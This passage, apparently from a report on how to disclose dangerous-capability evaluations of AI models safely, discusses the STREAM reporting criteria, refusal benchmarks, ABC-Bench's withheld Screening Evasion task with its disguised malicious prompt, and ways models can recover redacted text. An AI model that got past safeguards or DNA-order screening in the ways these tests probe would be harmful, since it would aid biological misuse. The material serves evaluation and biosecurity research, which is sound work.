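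The team should also set a rule for uncertain results before the test. The brewery team could treat the capability as absent only if the whole 95% interval lies below 60%, and as present only if the whole interval lies above it. With 200 questions, a score of 106 or less would rule the capability out and 134 or more would rule it in. Anything in between, including the model's 124, would be inconclusive. Setting the rule beforehand would stop the team from deciding after seeing the score whether to call 62% a narrow pass or a narrow fail. A cryptographic commitment could later prove that nobody had changed the questions or the rule.

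### What subscores give away

An overall score can hide the result that matters most. Suppose the brewery model got 34 of the 40 infection questions right and between 21 and 24 in each of the other themes. It would still score 62% overall, but 85% on infection, the subject most useful for ruining a brewery's beer. Sceptics and saboteurs both have good reason to want the infection score.

To hide the infection score, the team would have to withhold at least one other theme score as well, or publish only the total. If it left out the infection score alone, a reader could add up the other four themes, get 90, and subtract that from the total of 124.

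Most theme scores are less informative than they look. If the model were equally good at all five themes, chance alone would typically put about 18 points between the best and worst scores. Sceptics would then learn almost nothing from a table of theme scores, but attackers could still use it to find an apparent strength. A reasonable compromise is to publish a theme score only when it differs from the others by much more than chance would explain, and to leave out the theme's name. For example, a report could state that "one of the five themes scored 85%", so that readers know the average is misleading but saboteurs don't know which theme to look at.

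SecureBio has done something similar with *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models refuse dangerous requests, not whether they could carry them out. The researchers put 542 prompts to 52 models, ten times each. Models should refuse 398 of the prompts and answer the other 144, which are harmless biology questions. Three AI graders decided by majority vote whether each response contained the substance of what the prompt asked for, correct or not. Refusal rates on the dangerous prompts ranged from 5.6% to 96.4% across the models.

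In this case, two subscores are much better than one total. A model that refused everything would handle 398 of the 542 prompts correctly, or 73%, yet be useless to biologists. Separate scores expose this kind of problem, as with the model that refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones.

Marshall and colleagues were more careful with the results for individual themes. One theme accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous prompts that the four best-performing models wrongly answered, and 36 of the 52 models answered every prompt in it. The researchers published these figures but replaced the theme's name with a code. Malicious readers learn that most models share a gap, but they would have to find it themselves. That seems the right choice, because the public learns how widespread the problem is, and developers, who can fix it, can ask for access to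 the prompts and test their own models.

The main scores also leak information, as any ranking of models does, because they show which models refuse least often. The most permissive model answered 379 of the 398 dangerous prompts, so its name may be all a malicious reader needs. However, the test did not measure whether the answers were accurate, so it doesn't show how much they would help.

BioTIER also shows that a score can go out of date within weeks. Marshall and colleagues first tested four leading models in May 2026 and ran them again on July 2, with the same prompts and grading:

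| Model | Dangerous prompts refused, May | Dangerous prompts refused, July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

Chance cannot explain the three large changes. Each score came from ten runs of the same 398 prompts, so the only random error is run-to-run variation, with a standard error of at most 0.8 points. The safeguards around the models had changed. In May, none of Gemini's refusals came from Google's filter on requests to the model, and in July almost all of them did. Scores on the harmless prompts moved by no more than about 2 points.

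A model's name is therefore not enough to identify what evaluators tested, especially when the score depends on safeguards that the developer can change at any time. Marshall and colleagues list the date they ran each model. Without those dates, someone who tested Gemini in July and got 73.5% might well conclude that the original 45.5% was a mistake.

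## Describing the method without operational detail

A score means little to readers who don't know what the model had to do to get it. Evaluators can describe the task in a phrase or in fifty pages, but the danger depends more on which details they include than on the length.

### From the subject to the exact prompt

There are roughly six levels of detail at which evaluators can describe a test:

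| Level | Brewery test | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | "We tested brewing knowledge" | Only that some test took place |
| Capability | Working out what caused a fermentation fault | Whether the ability matters to the threat |
| Task type | 200 multiple-choice questions, each about a fault in a batch of beer | Whether the test measures that ability |
| Tools and limits | A search engine and 2,000 tokens per answer | Whether the set-up held the model back |
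| Scoring rule | One mark for a right answer, none for a refusal | What a given score means |
| Exact prompt | The full text of all 200 questions | Whether the questions are clear, and whether a rerun gives the same score |

Some developers disclose only the subject of an evaluation. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compared what eight developers disclosed about their models in 2025. For Llama 4, Meta said it had tested whether the model could help people plan or carry out chemical or biological attacks, but did not describe the tests' scope or method.

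Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" and disclosed that they covered specific steps in making a weapon. But Reed, McCaslin and Righetti note in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that readers could not tell whether the model had to recall facts or make plans.

Readers need to know the task type before they can judge a test's validity. Someone who learns that the brewery test is multiple choice can object that a real saboteur won't have four options to choose from. Readers also need to know which tools the model had, because tools can change what a test measures. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* warns that a model with web access may look up an answer instead of working it out. On one biology test, web access raised o3's score by 7% but didn't change o4-mini's.

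A description of a test usually becomes hazardous when it includes the exact prompt. McCaslin and colleagues list examples of information that could be dangerous to publish, including how to acquire a weapon, how to carry out a critical part of an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. A report can describe a test in general terms without including any of this information.

Even the name of a little-known capability or the scoring rule for a written answer can reveal operational detail. A rule that gives one mark for the right option reveals none, but a rule that lists seven steps and gives a mark for each discloses the procedure. Evaluators can usually solve this by publishing the number of steps and how they marked partial answers, without listing the steps.

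### What STREAM asks for

Most of STREAM's 28 criteria concern details that help readers judge a test without helping anyone cause harm:

| Group | Criteria | What developers should report | Possible hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat model; which scores would show that the capability is present or absent; an example item and answer | The threat model, the example |
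| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of items; the answer format and scoring; who wrote and checked the key. For human graders: who they were, how they graded and how often they agreed. For an AI grader: which model it was, its instructions and how it compared with other graders | The grading instructions |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version; the safeguards and any attempts to bypass them; the prompts, tools and limits | Ways past safeguards, some prompts |
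| Model performance | 3 | The average or maximum score; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions | Few |
| Baseline | 5 | For a human baseline: who took part, how they scored and under what conditions. Without one: why not, and what to compare the score with instead | Few |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion; what would have changed it; a forecast; how long staff had to review the results; any disagreements | Few |

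By a rough count, only six of STREAM's 28 criteria ask for something that could help an attacker directly: the threat model, the example item, the two sets of grading instructions, the attempts to bypass safeguards and the elicitation methods. Developers can replace sensitive details in these with an attestation. The other 22 mostly ask for facts like the number of runs or the qualifications of the human participants. Disclosing how long staff had to review the results could embarrass a developer, but it is less likely to endanger anyone. In one of STREAM's invented examples, the graders' agreement is 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which shows that the marking was fairly consistent without revealing any biology.

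No single test has to meet all 28 criteria. The six on graders don't apply to multiple-choice tests, and the two on working without a human baseline don't apply to tests that have one. The brewery test is multiple-choice and has a human baseline, so it has to meet the other 20.

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and further requirements for full credit. A report earns half a point for meeting the whole minimum, one point if it also includes most or all of the rest, and zero if it misses any of the minimum. On uncertainty, for example, the minimum is an error bar or similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of runs. If the brewery team reported its single run but no error bar, it would get zero, because meeting a full-credit requirement doesn't make up for missing the minimum.

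The information also has to be in the model report. A developer that uses a public test gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the original paper. This rule is strict, but copying a few figures into the report is easy and saves readers from looking them up.

McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every applicable criterion. They display the grades in a chart, which is more useful than a total because the brewery team could earn 17 points out of 20 while leaving out the threat model, the meaning of the scores and the example question. Without those, readers would struggle to judge whether the test was relevant.

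### How three model reports scored

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three model reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of the 23 criteria, they took the best grade that any test in any of the reports had earned. That grade was full satisfaction for eight criteria and partial satisfaction for another eight. None of the reports met the minimum for the other seven.

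Individual tests scored much lower than this composite. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best-described test reached 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's reached 5 of 19.

The unmet criteria included the example questions and elicitation details mentioned earlier, which developers may have left out to keep them secret. No developer stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion either. Secrecy is a poor excuse for that gap, because a developer can say, without revealing any test questions, that it would have raised its risk rating if the model had beaten experts on two tests.

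The gaps also differed between developers in ways that had little to do with hazard. All three used versions of the same virology test, but Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals without a human baseline, while the other two gave a human baseline without confidence intervals. Google DeepMind's original chart showed only that Gemini had improved on earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. However, the comparison favors Gemini on the virology test, because the experts had taken a harder version.

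These grades involve judgement, and all three researchers had helped to write STREAM. Two of them graded most tests independently, then all three settled disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. The reports came out before STREAM, so the developers were not trying to meet it. But the researchers had chosen some of the most detailed reports available, and some companies had published too little to compare.

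Later comparisons are broader but less detailed. The Future of Life Institute lists what each of the eight developers it covers disclosed, without grading it against STREAM. It found named tests, baselines and numerical results from the three developers above, but no mention of chemical or biological testing by DeepSeek or Alibaba.

Independent evaluators now publish some of the missing facts themselves. SecureBio reported that a pre-release OpenAI model scored 56.2% ± 0.5% on a molecular biology test over at least ten runs, with no refusals, and outscored every expert who took the test. The ±0.5% almost certainly covers only variation between runs, because a margin that small would require roughly 10,000 questions if it also included luck in the choice of questions. SecureBio could have made this clear in one more sentence. It has also adopted assessment principles that build on AEF-1, a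 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that STREAM excludes randomised trials, in which some people attempt a task with an AI's help and others without it. These trials are important evidence because they directly measure how much a model helps people. McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary advice on reporting them, such as describing details that also carry little hazard: how participants were recruited, how much training in AI use they received and what stopped the control group from using AI.

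### ABC-Bench, with one prompt missing

ABC-Bench, the set of agent tests that Reflection used for Beam, shows how much evaluators can publish about a sensitive test. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes three tasks. In Fragment Design, a model designs pieces of DNA that will join into a longer sequence. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes code for a laboratory robot that joins DNA. The most sensitive task, Screening Evasion, tests whether a model could get an order past the checks DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous requests.

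For all three tasks, the researchers published the general design, the tools, the scoring criteria in broad terms and the results of ten runs on each of eight models. They printed the prompts for two tasks and withheld the one for Screening Evasion. They recruited biologists with programming experience, who spent 175 hours on the tasks.

| Task | Experts' average score | Range of models' average scores | Models with a score | Prompt |
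|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | 0.33 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 8 of 8 | Published |
| Liquid Handling Robot | 0.20 | 0.51 to 1.00 | 8 of 8 | Published |
| Screening Evasion | 0.22 | 0.39 to 0.78 | 4 of 8 | Withheld |

Readers can use these details to check the paper's headline finding that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks. Four of the eight models have no score on Screening Evasion, since three refused every attempt and one refused about 90%. The finding can therefore hold for only the other four on that task.

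Readers can also check the total of 175 hours. The experts had at most five hours per task, so the 34 scored submissions took at most 170 hours. The total probably includes the two incomplete submissions that Liu and colleagues excluded, which would raise the limit to 180.

The published prompts let readers examine the human baseline on the other two tasks. The experts worked from an earlier version with more biological hints, which should have helped them. But they had to write scripts, although many biologists normally design DNA with dedicated software, and some lost marks through coding mistakes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have lowered the experts' scores. On Screening Evasion, readers know that the human and AI prompts differed but can't tell whether the difference made the task easier.

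Readers also can't interpret the refusals. The researchers worded the prompt to hide its malicious purpose, and some models recognised it anyway. A different disguise might have fooled those models, or an undisguised request might have made the other four refuse as well.

The scores are hard to interpret even with a prompt, because the tasks give partial credit. A robot script that loads the right equipment but moves the wrong amounts of liquid earns some credit but may produce nothing useful. An average of 0.78 on Screening Evasion therefore doesn't mean the model succeeded 78% of the time, and it may not have produced a single complete solution.

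Liu and colleagues tested the robot task in a real laboratory, where OpenAI's o4-mini wrote code that assembled DNA in all three attempts after a person passed error messages back to it. The robot was a different model from the one in the benchmark, so the experiment is better evidence that the skill is real than that any particular score is accurate. Screening Evasion had no similar experiment.

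An outsider could write a new test from the description of Screening Evasion, but its scores might not match the original's. The researchers revised their prompts several times to get the best performance from models, so the wording probably affects the scores. Even the two published prompts are not enough for an exact rerun, which also requires the input files and the grading program.

Withholding the third prompt still seems right. It is a ready-made disguised request that four of the eight models almost never refused, so publishing it could help someone with no skill in writing prompts. Liu and colleagues also justify publishing the benchmark by saying that its tasks test capabilities already documented in the literature. That fits the two open tasks, but they state elsewhere that Screening Evasion has no published protocol. The task's name and general description remain an attention hazard,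 although developers had already used the name in their model reports. An attestation from a biologist who had compared the human and AI prompts would fill the most important gap at little risk.

### When the test changes but its name stays

A vague description can also hide a change to a test. ProtocolQA, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a set of multiple-choice questions about what went wrong in laboratory procedures. To test o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI turned 108 of them into open-ended, short-answer questions, which it considered harder and more realistic.

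The brewery test shows how much such a change can matter. Suppose the model knows the answers to about 99 of the 200 questions and guesses the rest. With four options, it gets about 25 more right by luck and scores 62%. Without options, it scores 49%. If the team changed the format and reported only "49% on the brewery test", readers would think the model had fallen well below the 60% threshold, even though it knew as much as before. The threshold would also no longer be a valid comparison, because the novices scored 60% with options.

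OpenAI avoided both mistakes by disclosing the change and giving the new version to 19 scientists with PhDs, whose median score was 42% and whose consensus score was 54%. McCaslin and colleagues had cited this test as an example of developers altering benchmarks without clearly explaining the changes, but Reed and colleagues later praised OpenAI for flagging it "very clearly". The later verdict is fairer about the format. However, OpenAI didn't say in its description of the test who or what graded the short answers, or how strictly. If the grader had been harsher on a model than on the experts for just 13 of the 108 questions, the model's score would have been 12 points lower, a difference as large as the gap between the experts' two scores.

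The virology test in the same system card is a better example of a change that misled readers. OpenAI asked the models to choose one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden. OpenAI stated which format it used, and it could not have said that it was departing from SecureBio's recommendation, which had not yet been published. But readers had no warning that the format might be too easy to separate the two models.

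STREAM is surprisingly lenient about undisclosed changes to someone else's test. A developer must acknowledge and justify such changes to get full credit, but it can earn half a point just by stating the answer format. An undisclosed change seems serious enough to deserve zero, since it can invalidate every comparison with earlier scores.

Version numbers would help readers more than general warnings that a test may have changed. In the *GPT-5.6 August Update*, OpenAI cautions that its graders, datasets and other details change over time, so readers should generally not compare new scores with those in older system cards. The warning concerns tests of whether models produce forbidden content, but the same problem affects tests of dangerous capabilities. Readers learn that something may have changed, but not what. Liu and colleagues label their published prompts "v.1.0.0" and "v1.0.1" and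 the human version "baseline_v1". These labels reveal nothing hazardous, and they show that the people and the models took different versions.

### Rewriting a description of the brewery test

A poor model report might describe the brewery test like this:

> We tested the model's brewing capabilities with a comprehensive internal benchmark developed with domain experts. It performed comparably to people with limited experience. We concluded that the model does not pose a significant risk of brewery sabotage.

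This could describe an excellent test or a terrible one. The team could write this instead:

> The test measures whether the model can work out what caused a fault in a batch of beer, knowledge that a saboteur could use to cause one. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Three professional brewers wrote the questions, and two others checked the answer key. We ran version 1.0 of the test once, on the model we later released, with its safeguards switched off. The model had a search engine and up to 2,000 tokens per answer, and we spent 60 hours improving the prompts. It refused no questions and got 124 right (62%, with a 95% interval of 55% to 69%). Ten novice brewers with the same search engine averaged 60%. We had decided beforehand that 106 or fewer right answers would show that the model lacked this knowledge and 134 or more would show that it had it, so the result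 is inconclusive. The test does not show whether an amateur could use the model's answers in a real brewery.

The second version reveals nothing about brewing except that beer can go wrong. Yet it changes the conclusion, because the first version presented an inconclusive result as reassuring. It also lets sceptics object that ten novices are too few, or that the model could have found the answers with its search engine. The team would still lose points under STREAM for leaving out a forecast, any internal disagreements and an example question. The missing example matters most, because without one readers have to trust the team that the questions are good.

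## Redacted and substituted example tasks

An example question can show readers what a test demands better than most descriptions. Evaluators have three ways to make an example safe to publish. Redaction blacks out the hazardous details of a real question. Substitution keeps the structure of a real question but replaces the dangerous subject with a harmless one of equal difficulty. Imitation means writing a new question on the same subject and in the same style, using only facts that are safe to publish.

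### One brewery question, three ways

Suppose this question is in the brewery test:

> A lager smells of butter. The brewer chilled it as soon as fermentation began to slow. What is the most likely cause?
>
> A. The yeast went dormant before it could reabsorb a buttery by-product.
> B. Sunlight reached the beer.
> C. The hops were stale.
> D. The beer contained too much gas.

The right answer is A, which earns one mark. The team could publish any of these versions:

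- Redacted: "A lager smells of [REDACTED]. The brewer [ONE ACTION REDACTED] as soon as fermentation began to slow. What is the most likely cause? [FOUR OPTIONS REDACTED, one sentence each]"
- Substituted: "A loaf is dense and heavy. The baker chilled the dough as soon as it began to rise. What is the most likely cause?" The right option is that the cold stopped the yeast before it had made enough gas.
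- Imitated: "A beer in a clear bottle smells of skunk after an afternoon in the sun. What is the most likely cause?" The right option is that light broke down compounds from the hops, which the team considers common knowledge.

| Version | Difficulty | Relevance | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted | Readers can't try the question, so they have to rely on the team's description | Readers see that the model must work back from a symptom and a mistake to a cause | Readers see the format but can't check the answer |
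| Substituted | Readers can try it, but must trust that bread is as hard as beer | Readers see the type of reasoning but not the subject | Readers can check the substitute's answer |
| Imitated | Readers can try it, but it may be easier than the real questions, because safe facts are often well known | Readers see the subject and perhaps the type of reasoning | Readers can check the imitation's answer |

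Only the redacted version is evidence about an actual test question. The team wrote the bread and skunk questions for publication, so they could be excellent even if half the test were badly written.

The bread question also leaks information, because its readers learn that chilling yeast too early causes trouble, and a saboteur could apply this to beer. A question about a car that won't start would leak nothing, but it would show very little about a brewing test.

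The team would need more people than it has to show that its substitute is as hard as the original. If ten novices answer each question and about 60% get it right, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of 22 percentage points. With 100 novices per question, the standard error falls to 7 points. Even then, questions that are equally hard for novices may not be equally hard for the model, whose training data probably includes far more about bread than about secret brewing faults.

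The best choice is often to publish both a redacted question, so readers can see part of the real test, and a complete substitute or imitation that they can try themselves.

### STREAM's example-item criterion

Under STREAM, a model report must print at least one question or task from each test, with a sample answer, to earn half a point for its examples. McCaslin and colleagues let developers redact major parts of an example, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. The report earns the full point only if it also states whether the example is representative of the test in difficulty and threat relevance, and explains any way it isn't.

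The invented example is a request for a protocol for modifying a pathogen. Most of the question is readable, including the four things an answer should contain and the kind of laboratory the model may assume, but the pathogen's name and the characteristic to change are missing. Fewer than 30 words of the sample answer remain. The two longest gaps are labeled as four steps totaling about 600 words and three safety procedures totaling about 450 words. According to a note, the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty and requires a typical level of technical detail.

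The step lengths, about 150 words each, suggest a detailed procedure, whereas a plain black bar could hide a single sentence. The percentile shows that the question is neither unusually easy nor unusually hard. But the note doesn't specify whether "difficulty" means difficulty for people or for models, and it doesn't directly address threat relevance, which the full point requires. The specimen also has no marking scheme, so readers can't see what would make an answer score badly.

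The brewery team could give only a rough percentile because, with ten novices, a question can have only 11 possible success rates. On average, about 18 of the 200 questions would share each rate.

The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to make clear that their public example tasks are low-risk. A task designed to be low-risk may well be easier than a typical question, or less relevant to the threat. Developers who follow this advice should therefore also follow STREAM's rule and tell readers how the example differs from the rest of the test.

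### What developers have published

Reed and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why the spring 2025 model reports they graded had no example questions. Developers may fear revealing something dangerous or having the question end up in training data. Redaction can often address the first concern. The second is weak for a single question. If every future model memorised one brewery question, scores would rise by at most half a point, and the team could prevent that by retiring the question.

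*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an older study, shows how much a developer can publish. OpenAI gave 100 people five tasks about biological threats. Half had access to GPT-4 and the internet, and half had only the internet. OpenAI withheld the list of tasks and the marking scheme, but published one task and a sample criterion for each of the three scales that graders used. It also explained that on accuracy, anyone who missed an early step got no marks for more advanced ones, which is important for understanding the grading and reveals no biology.

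McCaslin and colleagues and Reed and colleagues both cite this OpenAI study as a precedent for redaction. OpenAI used grey bars to hide parts of a sample exchange with GPT-4, but it left the pathogen's name in the sample task it published. It based each task on a different process and organism to limit what participants could learn, which also limits how much one published task reveals about the others.

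More recent reports describe the format of their tests better than the content. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI gives the number of questions, the format, an expert baseline and a threshold for each of four tests of laboratory troubleshooting, but no example question. The closest it comes is naming one kind of error that experts introduced into their procedures. OpenAI describes some questions in another 60-question test as obscure to anyone outside the field. One redacted example would help readers tell whether such questions are obscure because they are dangerous or because they are trivial.

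Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 also gives no example question from its virology tests, but it includes the full scale experts used to rate the model's help. The scale runs from 0, for nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Its wording isn't specific to virology, so publishing it is harmless, and it makes the results much easier to interpret. For example, the biology experts' median rating of 2 means the model saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. One chemistry expert gave the model 0, while two others found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert. The scale lets readers see how large that disagreement is, although they can't see what the experts asked the model to do.

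Both companies also substitute entire tests. Anthropic had five biologists, each working with an expert in language models, spend 16 hours on a plan to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Because the exercise was defensive, Anthropic could publish the task and describe a specific trade-off that specialists noticed and the model did not. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. But when Anthropic's own science fellows used the model to plan something dangerous, reviewers rated the results only marginally feasible. The people and the tasks differed, so these findings are compatible, but they show why nobody should assume that a harmless subject is as hard as a dangerous one.

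Both companies also tested whether models could predict which variants of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly. OpenAI gave its model 5,000 sequences with known results and asked it to score another 1,000. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.529 with the laboratory results, above a simple baseline's 0.288 but below the threshold of 0.600. Substituting a harmless virus let OpenAI publish these details. But OpenAI describes the skill only as a possible proxy for "some dual-use biological design capabilities". Whether performance on such substitutes tracks dangerous ability is an open question, as it is for whole sets of publishable questions.

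### Choosing examples fairly

Developers choose their own examples and have an incentive to choose flattering ones. If a fifth of the brewery questions were badly written, the team would still have 160 good ones to pick from. An easy example also makes a model look safer whatever its score, because readers will take a low score on easy questions as a sign that the model is weak and won't be alarmed by a high one.

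Evaluators can avoid unrepresentative examples by drawing them at random and publishing the selection rule. They could release a small subset with transcripts of the model's answers, so that readers could also see whether the model failed because it lacked the knowledge or because its search tool crashed.

Suppose that a share p of the questions are unsound, meaning that they are ambiguous, irrelevant or wrongly marked. The chance that a randomly drawn question is sound is 1 − p, so the chance that k of them are all sound is

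(1 − p)^k

If this chance is below 5% for some value of p, a sample with no unsound questions is good evidence that the true share is lower. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

If five randomly chosen questions are all sound, we can be 95% confident that less than 45% of all the questions are unsound. This limit falls to 26% if ten questions are all sound and 9.5% if 30 are, but if one of the 30 is unsound, it is about 15%. For a single sound question, the limit is 95%, so STREAM's one example can illustrate a test but provides almost no evidence about the other questions, even if the developer picks it at random.

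The formula assumes a very large test. The limit is slightly lower for a test with only 200 questions. If 30 published questions are all sound, readers can be 95% confident that at most 17 of the 200 (8.5%) are unsound. That many unsound questions could still change a close result. The brewery model passed its threshold by four questions, so the team would have to publish 105 sound questions before readers could be 95% confident that fewer than four were unsound.

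The formula also assumes that the team draws only once. If 20% of the questions are unsound, five random ones will all be sound about a third of the time. A team that secretly drew three sets and published the best would have a flawless set about 70% of the time. A team could rule this out by giving an outsider a numbered list of the questions and announcing that next Saturday's lottery numbers will decide which ones it publishes.

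Some questions may be too dangerous to include in the draw. If the team excluded 120 hazardous questions from a set of 200, the sample would represent only the other 80, which are probably the least relevant to the threat. The team should therefore disclose how many it excluded and why. With redaction, the team can instead draw from all 200 questions and black out the details afterwards.

Finally, readers need to be able to judge the questions they see. If the options are hidden, for example, they can't check whether the answer key is right. The team could solve this by giving the same random sample, unredacted, to an independent brewer. If the brewer attested that all 30 questions were sound, readers could calculate an upper limit on the share of bad questions in the full set.

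### Guessing the missing words

Redaction fails if readers can fill in the gaps. A redacted question is effectively a fill-in-the-blank exercise, and language models are good at those.

Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, measured how often a model could recover names, places, dates and similar details hidden in three kinds of document. Their system first searches a collection of background documents for ones related to the redacted text. It then finds the passages most relevant to each gap and gives them to a language model, which guesses the missing words. The system repeats this until it has filled every gap. The table shows how often a small model recovered the exact words:

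| Background documents | Biographies | Court rulings | Synthetic clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 1% | 18% |
| General information | 8% | 11% | 19% |
| General information and the originals of other redacted documents | 10% | 14% | 42% |
| All of these and the original of the same document | 80% | 66% | 91% |

The case in the last row could happen in practice because some test questions are based on published material. ProtocolQA's questions, for example, are based on common laboratory procedures. Anyone who finds the source of a redacted question can read the missing words there.

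Charpentier and Lison conclude that most indirect identifiers, such as a person's job or nationality, can be recovered even with modest background knowledge, but their results for court rulings don't quite support this. With general information, the two models they tested recovered only 11% to 12% of these details exactly and scored at most 48% on a measure that credits partial matches.

However, an attacker may not need the exact words. The researchers also trained a model to identify the person in each court ruling from a list of 127 names. Before the system had filled any gaps, the model ranked the right name in its top ten 28% of the time, compared with 8% by chance.

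These experiments covered personal details, so they are only a rough guide to technical questions. Technical gaps may be easier to fill because science limits the possible answers. A person in a court case could live in almost any town, but only a few things make beer smell of butter. The models were also small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and today's best models would probably do better. But the biographies and court rulings were already public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, which would inflate the results.

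The shape of a redaction can also reveal information. *Unsupervised Text Deidentification* (2022) includes examples in which models identified a person from a document with at least 95% of its words masked. The masks preserved the punctuation and the number of words, which the models could use as clues. The examples were selected successes, so they show that such identification is possible but not how often it works.

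STREAM's example hides an even larger share of its sample answer, but it gives only approximate lengths, which is safer than one mask per word. Exact lengths would hint at the answer to the brewery question, because the right option has 11 words, the others have four to six, and experienced test-takers know that the longest option is often correct.

The text around a redaction can also be a clue to what was removed. The contents page of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026 lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]". It comes between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights, so a reader might guess that it also concerns security.

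### Testing a redaction before release

Reviewers who see the unredacted text, as METR did for a pilot risk report by Anthropic (2025), can judge whether a company has hidden too much, but are less able to judge whether it has hidden enough. Having seen the missing words, they can't easily tell whether a reader who hasn't would guess them.

A proper test needs people and models that have never seen the original. Charpentier and Lison suggest using models like theirs to check documents before release. For the brewery question, the team could proceed as follows:

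1. List what must stay secret, in this case the smell, the brewer's action and the cause, and decide which paraphrases would count as a correct guess.
2. Give the redacted question to experienced brewers and to several of the strongest available models, and ask for their best guess at each gap.
3. Repeat this with a search engine and everything the team has already published about the test.
4. Ask a control group to make the same guesses knowing only that the question is about a fault in a beer.
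5. Wherever the testers do clearly better than the control group, remove more of the context and try again with new testers.

The control group matters because a buttery smell is a common fault that some people would guess anyway. Suppose 9 of 20 testers name it, compared with 2 of 20 in the control group. The mention of fermentation slowing probably reveals it. If the team cuts that phrase and only 3 of 20 new testers guess correctly, the remaining text probably reveals little about the smell.

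*Unsupervised Text Deidentification* automates the last step. A program finds and masks words until a model can no longer narrow the document's subject down to fewer than a set number of people. The brewery team could similarly keep cutting until at least five different faults fit the question.

A model that refuses to guess may still be able to, so developers should test an internal version without safeguards. They should do this on their own computers so that the question doesn't leak during the test.

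A test in which nobody recovers the redacted cause is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If none of ten testers recovers it, the sampling formula gives 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of similar testers would. That limit is far too high for a detail that could help someone build a weapon. A determined attacker may also have more time and better models than the testers did, and the redacted question will stay public as models improve. Developers should therefore remove more than today's tests suggest they need to, and use a substitute or an imitation if that leaves too little for readers to learn from.

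## How WMDP's filtered proxy questions were made

Evaluators can also publish a whole test if it consists of proxy questions, which stand in for the dangerous ones. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) does this for biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, organised the project with the data company Scale AI and announced it in a March 2024 post, *The WMDP Benchmark*.

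In the WMDP paper, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) said they wanted a public test because private evaluations kept outside researchers from studying the risks, and each covered only a few specific routes to harm. There was also no public test for research on unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a trained model.

The current version has 3,668 four-option questions: 1,987 on cybersecurity, 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. The project cost more than $200,000, or roughly $50 a question. At that price, the 200-question brewery test would cost about $10,000.

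### From threat models to questions

The experts wrote threat models before writing any questions. In cybersecurity, they divided an attack into four stages: gathering information about the target, finding a weakness and building a tool to exploit it, breaking in, and keeping control afterwards. The chemistry model has five stages, from obtaining materials to using the weapon. The biology model begins with planning, repeats a cycle of designing, building and testing, and ends with release. The experts then asked what an attacker would need to know at each stage.

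They also sorted knowledge into three levels of hazard. The lowest is general science, which a model should keep. The highest is knowledge that would directly help someone build a weapon, which is too dangerous to publish. WMDP's questions come from the specialist knowledge in between, and the experts looked for it in three places:

- Precursors are things an attacker would have to know first. In biology, published research on enhancing existing pathogens is a precursor to developing new ones.
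- Neighbours belong to the same topic as the dangerous knowledge but are less sensitive. Some chemistry topics contain both harmless and dangerous questions, so the experts chose ones near the boundary.
- Components are single parts of a larger whole. A cyberweapon has one part that spreads it, another that triggers it and another that does the damage, and a question can cover one of these without explaining how to combine them.

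The experts mostly chose knowledge that helps attackers more than defenders. Otherwise, anyone who used WMDP to decide what a model should forget might also make it worse at preventing attacks.

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one for quality. Using different organisations is sensible because colleagues may share mistaken assumptions. Many of the biology questions came from open-access papers. This makes the questions safer to publish, but a model may have memorised the papers in training.

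### Removing sensitive questions

Li and colleagues then filtered the questions in three ways:

1. Experts flagged any question that they considered sensitive, each using their own view of the risks. The team dropped every flagged question immediately.
2. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two further experts judged whether each question in those subjects was sensitive.
3. With help from outside lawyers, the team assessed the publication against two sets of US export controls. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover weapons and related technical information, and the Export Administration Regulations cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses.

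The cybersecurity questions, which make up 54% of the test, did not go through the second filter.

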